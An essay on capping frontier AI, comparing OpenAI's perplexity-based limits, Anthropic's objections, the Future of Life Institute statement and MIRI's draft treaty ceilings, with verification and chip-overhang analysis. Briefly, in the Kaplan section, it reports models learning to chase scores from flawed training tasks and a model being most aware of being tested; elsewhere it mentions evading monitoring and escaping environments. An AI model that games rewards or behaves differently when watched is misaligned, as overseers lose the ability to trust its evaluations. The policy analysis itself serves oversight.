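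On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers could share perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a metric (Pachocki, 2026). A model's loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. More efficient pretraining lowers the loss, so a regulator using this metric instead of a compute cap would not have to estimate how much the algorithms had improved.

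Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He comes closest to giving a number in a passage where he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI is close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, so another drop of the same size would take the company to about 0.70.

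On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their post names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. The 2023 pause letter did set a first limit, at GPT-4, and asked governments to step in if the labs did not pause, but it also gave no way to check compliance.

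Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

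A company can also manipulate loss easily and at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and adding other training objectives. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a lab making a model unable to write one letter of the alphabet, which would make its perplexity infinite however capable it was.

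Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. He considers these more dangerous because a flaw in one training task can teach a model to chase scores. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models in which the larger models misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because all four models come from one company and, as Kaplan acknowledges, Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested.

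Losses are also hard to compare between labs, which test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.225 for its best internal model. If these were on OpenAI's scale, Claude 1 would already have been far past the point where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Manheim notes that Anthropic's use of more tokens per word lowers its perplexity. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Ivanov did so for 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still lists comparability as one of the measure's two obvious problems, but he finds the measure useful for following one company's models over time.

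Ivanov's results are the best available evidence of what a perplexity cap would achieve. Among those 19 models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, while the open-weight frontier rose by 13.3. A cap would therefore have slowed progress to about 52% of its usual rate (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. Labs under a cap would presumably put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict, so it would probably halve the pace at most.

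Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, including their general capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the labs would test models before release. These measures cover more than compute or perplexity, but he too gives no number at which a lab would have to stop.

Neither Aguirre nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have responded publicly to either company by 5 December 2026.

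## Freezing at the frontier or rolling back below it

The Future of Life Institute left numbers out altogether when it released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public must strongly support it. (The institute's website now dates the Statement to September 2025 and its press release to March 2026.)

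Nearly 65,000 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute sent out its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon after the release. By June 2026 the counter on the institute's website showed 134,015, about four times the 2023 letter's total. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

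### What the missing number buys and costs

The Statement attracted signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry in large part because it names no compute cap. People who want a cap above the frontier, a freeze or a rollback could all sign it, and did. Aguirre, who speaks for the Statement in the press release, had proposed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP seven months earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents its draft treaty as what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice, but sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

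The signatories disagree on whether they are asking for a ban. In the same press release, Max Tegmark says experts want to ban the race to superintelligence, while Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, a view compatible with any of the three positions on compute.

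The omission makes the prohibition hard to enforce. A regulator couldn't apply the test until a training run was over, which was also a problem with the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". A company could begin a run of 10^28 FLOP and sincerely say that it was only trying to build a better coding assistant. The Statement and the press release also define superintelligence differently. In the Statement's preamble, which Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release it only has to do so on "most". The institute didn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

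Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is legally presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of the developer's intent. Such a presumption needs a numerical limit, and the institute gave none in the Statement, the press release or the newsletter. The closest it has come is still Aguirre's personal proposal and the approval thresholds in its 2023 scorecard.

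### The case for going below the frontier

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a rollback in a Time magazine essay published a week after the 2023 letter. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time to offset more efficient algorithms, but he gave no starting figure.

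Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose specific limits. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

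The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. The main reason they give for the low ceiling is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI's team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. The team also assumed that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model by then.

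The fog argument supports a low ceiling, but it would support 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP just as well as 10^24. The reasons for not going lower are practical, since a lower ceiling would give up useful models and be harder to enforce. MIRI calls the thresholds a best guess and a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

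Others had reached similar figures. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, recommended 10^24 FLOP as the initial level for a moratorium, partly because the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that the thresholds in treaty proposals generally start lower than those in national laws, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, although many of them trigger regulation rather than a ban. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, one of those they review, sets an absolute prohibition at 2.5×10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level, and reserves everything between 10^23 FLOP and that figure for a joint international laboratory.

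Andrea Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It depends less on a single compute threshold because it also bans AIs that improve other AIs and systems that can escape their environments. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he called compute the best available proxy but said policy shouldn't rely on it alone.

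### Four limits on one scale

The table compares the draft treaty's ceiling with the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4 and with Aguirre's cap. The costs are scaled up from MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The chip counts assume H100s running at a third of their rated speed. The dates assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

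| Limit on a training run | Compared with Grok 4 | Cost of the largest legal run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | When a run at the limit could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | 1/500 | $1 million | 350 | early 2031 |
| 2×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 1/25 | $20 million | 7,000 | mid-2028 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | equal | $500 million | 170,000 | at once |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | double | $1 billion | 350,000 | at once |

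Rolling back below the frontier gives a much larger margin of safety than freezing at it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also sorts thresholds by their position relative to the frontier. Above the frontier, new capabilities may appear that are hard to predict, and at the frontier, models may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice, but it risks needless regulation. These labels go out of date quickly. The paper placed 10^26 FLOP above the frontier in March 2025, a month after Grok-3 had passed that level.

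A freeze at Grok 4's level would do little to stop capabilities from rising. Some of Anthropic's frontier models from 2026 could have used five times as much compute and stayed within the limit. The most capable model used to come from roughly the largest known training run, so a regulator could freeze both with one number. To stop capabilities from rising now, the regulator would have to set the limit well below the largest run, and outsiders don't know how far below.

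Developers would lose the most under the draft treaty, which would limit a lab to spending about a million dollars on training a new general-purpose model. A cap at Grok 4's level or at 10^27 FLOP would rule out only training runs larger than any that developers are publicly known to have made. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as work on designs for better AI chips. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because algorithms could keep improving under a cap on compute alone.

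At first, verification looks like the rollback's biggest weakness. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A secret run at Grok 4's level would need a site big enough to find easily, while one at 10^24 FLOP would need about 350 chips. The treaty therefore requires owners to keep any cluster bigger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of that size.

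A rollback is easier to check than a freeze at large, declared data centres, though harder at small sites. To enforce a freeze, inspectors have to tell one forbidden run from several permitted ones on the same chips. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, they can check whether a large site is doing any sustained training at all, since Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could reach that total in little over an hour. They could also require slow cables between chips, which, at least with 2025's algorithms, would let a company serve its existing models but not train new ones.

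### How long a low ceiling stays low

A rollback in compute is not the same as a rollback in capability. At a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed to match GPT-4 four years after its release, in March 2027, comes to

2×10^25 / 3^4 ≈ 2.5×10^23 FLOP

A developer could therefore train four models as capable as GPT-4 with less compute than the treaty allows for a single run. On the same assumption, the ceiling has been high enough to train a model that capable since around the end of 2025, soon after MIRI published it. A government that wanted to return to capabilities below GPT-4's would need a ceiling below 2.5×10^23 FLOP by March 2027. About 90 H100s could reach that in 100 days, and inspectors would struggle with clusters of that size.

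The treaty's ceiling still delays more capable models, but the dates in the table are uncertain. If the yearly gain were tenfold, new models could match Grok 4 by early 2028 under the treaty's ceiling and by December 2026 under one at GPT-4's level, so the higher ceiling would already have failed. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The research ban is meant to stop these gains, and if it worked perfectly, the ceiling would never need to be lowered.

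Since it won't work perfectly, somebody has to be able to lower the cap. The head of the treaty's technical body could do so immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This process is much faster than the annual meeting in Geneva that Miotti and Wasil proposed for their own treaty, and about as fast as the review "every couple of months" that Scholefield and colleagues quote from another proposal. The veto is the weak part, because a country ahead in algorithms would have a reason to use it.

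*On the Gladstone Report*, a LessWrong page about an earlier set of proposed thresholds, includes the blunter argument that regulators are very unlikely ever to lower a threshold, so they have to start well below what today's algorithms seem to require. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty's number to GPT-4's, and also to doubt Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, which depends on regulators lowering the threshold.

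### Models already in use

A ceiling on new training doesn't withdraw any existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and under their treaty people could go on using all of them. Developers could not improve them much, because any further training of an older model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. ChatGPT users would keep the models they had when the treaty took effect but miss out on the better ones that would otherwise have followed. The rule would favour companies that are already ahead, since OpenAI, for example, could keep selling a model that no new competitor could legally match.

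The drafters left old models alone partly because many of them can't be withdrawn. Developers have published these models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's own servers, and companies retire old models anyway, but it couldn't switch off a model stored on thousands of private hard drives. Arms control has gone below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but those ships couldn't be copied and distributed the way weights can.

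This difficulty is an argument for stopping early, since every powerful model that a developer releases may be impossible to recall. It also counts against any plan that depends on undoing a release later. A government that sets a high cap now could lower it for new training if things go wrong, but the models trained in the meantime would remain.

Leaving old models in use was also safer when MIRI wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 wouldn't obviously speed up work towards superintelligence much. If a model can do that, they write, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which takes more invasive measures. If Anthropic's models account for much of the recent speed-up in its development work, a treaty signed now would need those extra controls from the start, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would protect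 less than it would have in 2025.

### The stored-up chips

A common objection to any halt is that computing power builds up while it lasts, because chipmakers keep producing chips that nobody is allowed to use for larger training runs. When the halt ends or a country breaks it, developers jump straight to a scale they would otherwise have reached gradually, with less time to notice problems along the way.

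Some of this surplus exists already. At a third of its rated speed, New Carlisle could do a run of about 2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, four times Grok 4's compute. If governments froze training at Grok 4's level for four years while the largest site doubled in capacity every year, that site could then do a run 64 times the size of Grok 4's. If researchers had also made algorithms three times more efficient each year, the run would be worth about 5,000 times Grok 4's, with algorithms contributing more of the increase than hardware. A rollback to 10^24 FLOP would make the jump larger, because New Carlisle could go from that level to 2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days without any new chips.

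The draft treaty's governing council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly but not enough to build up a stockpile. Combined with the research ban, this would keep both factors in the calculation small. Even without a production limit, demand for chips might fall during a halt, since companies buy them partly to train bigger models, though they would still want plenty to serve customers. Regulators could also end a halt gradually by raising the cap a little every day on a published schedule, so that training compute would grow steadily instead of jumping all at once.

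None of these replies helps much if a country leaves the agreement, because existing chips would be enough for a large training run. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips. If governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries time to intervene. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of today's AI, and because they think inspectors could track the chips well enough. With the chips still running, a country that expelled the inspectors could repeat Grok 4's training run at a site like New Carlisle in about 25 days.
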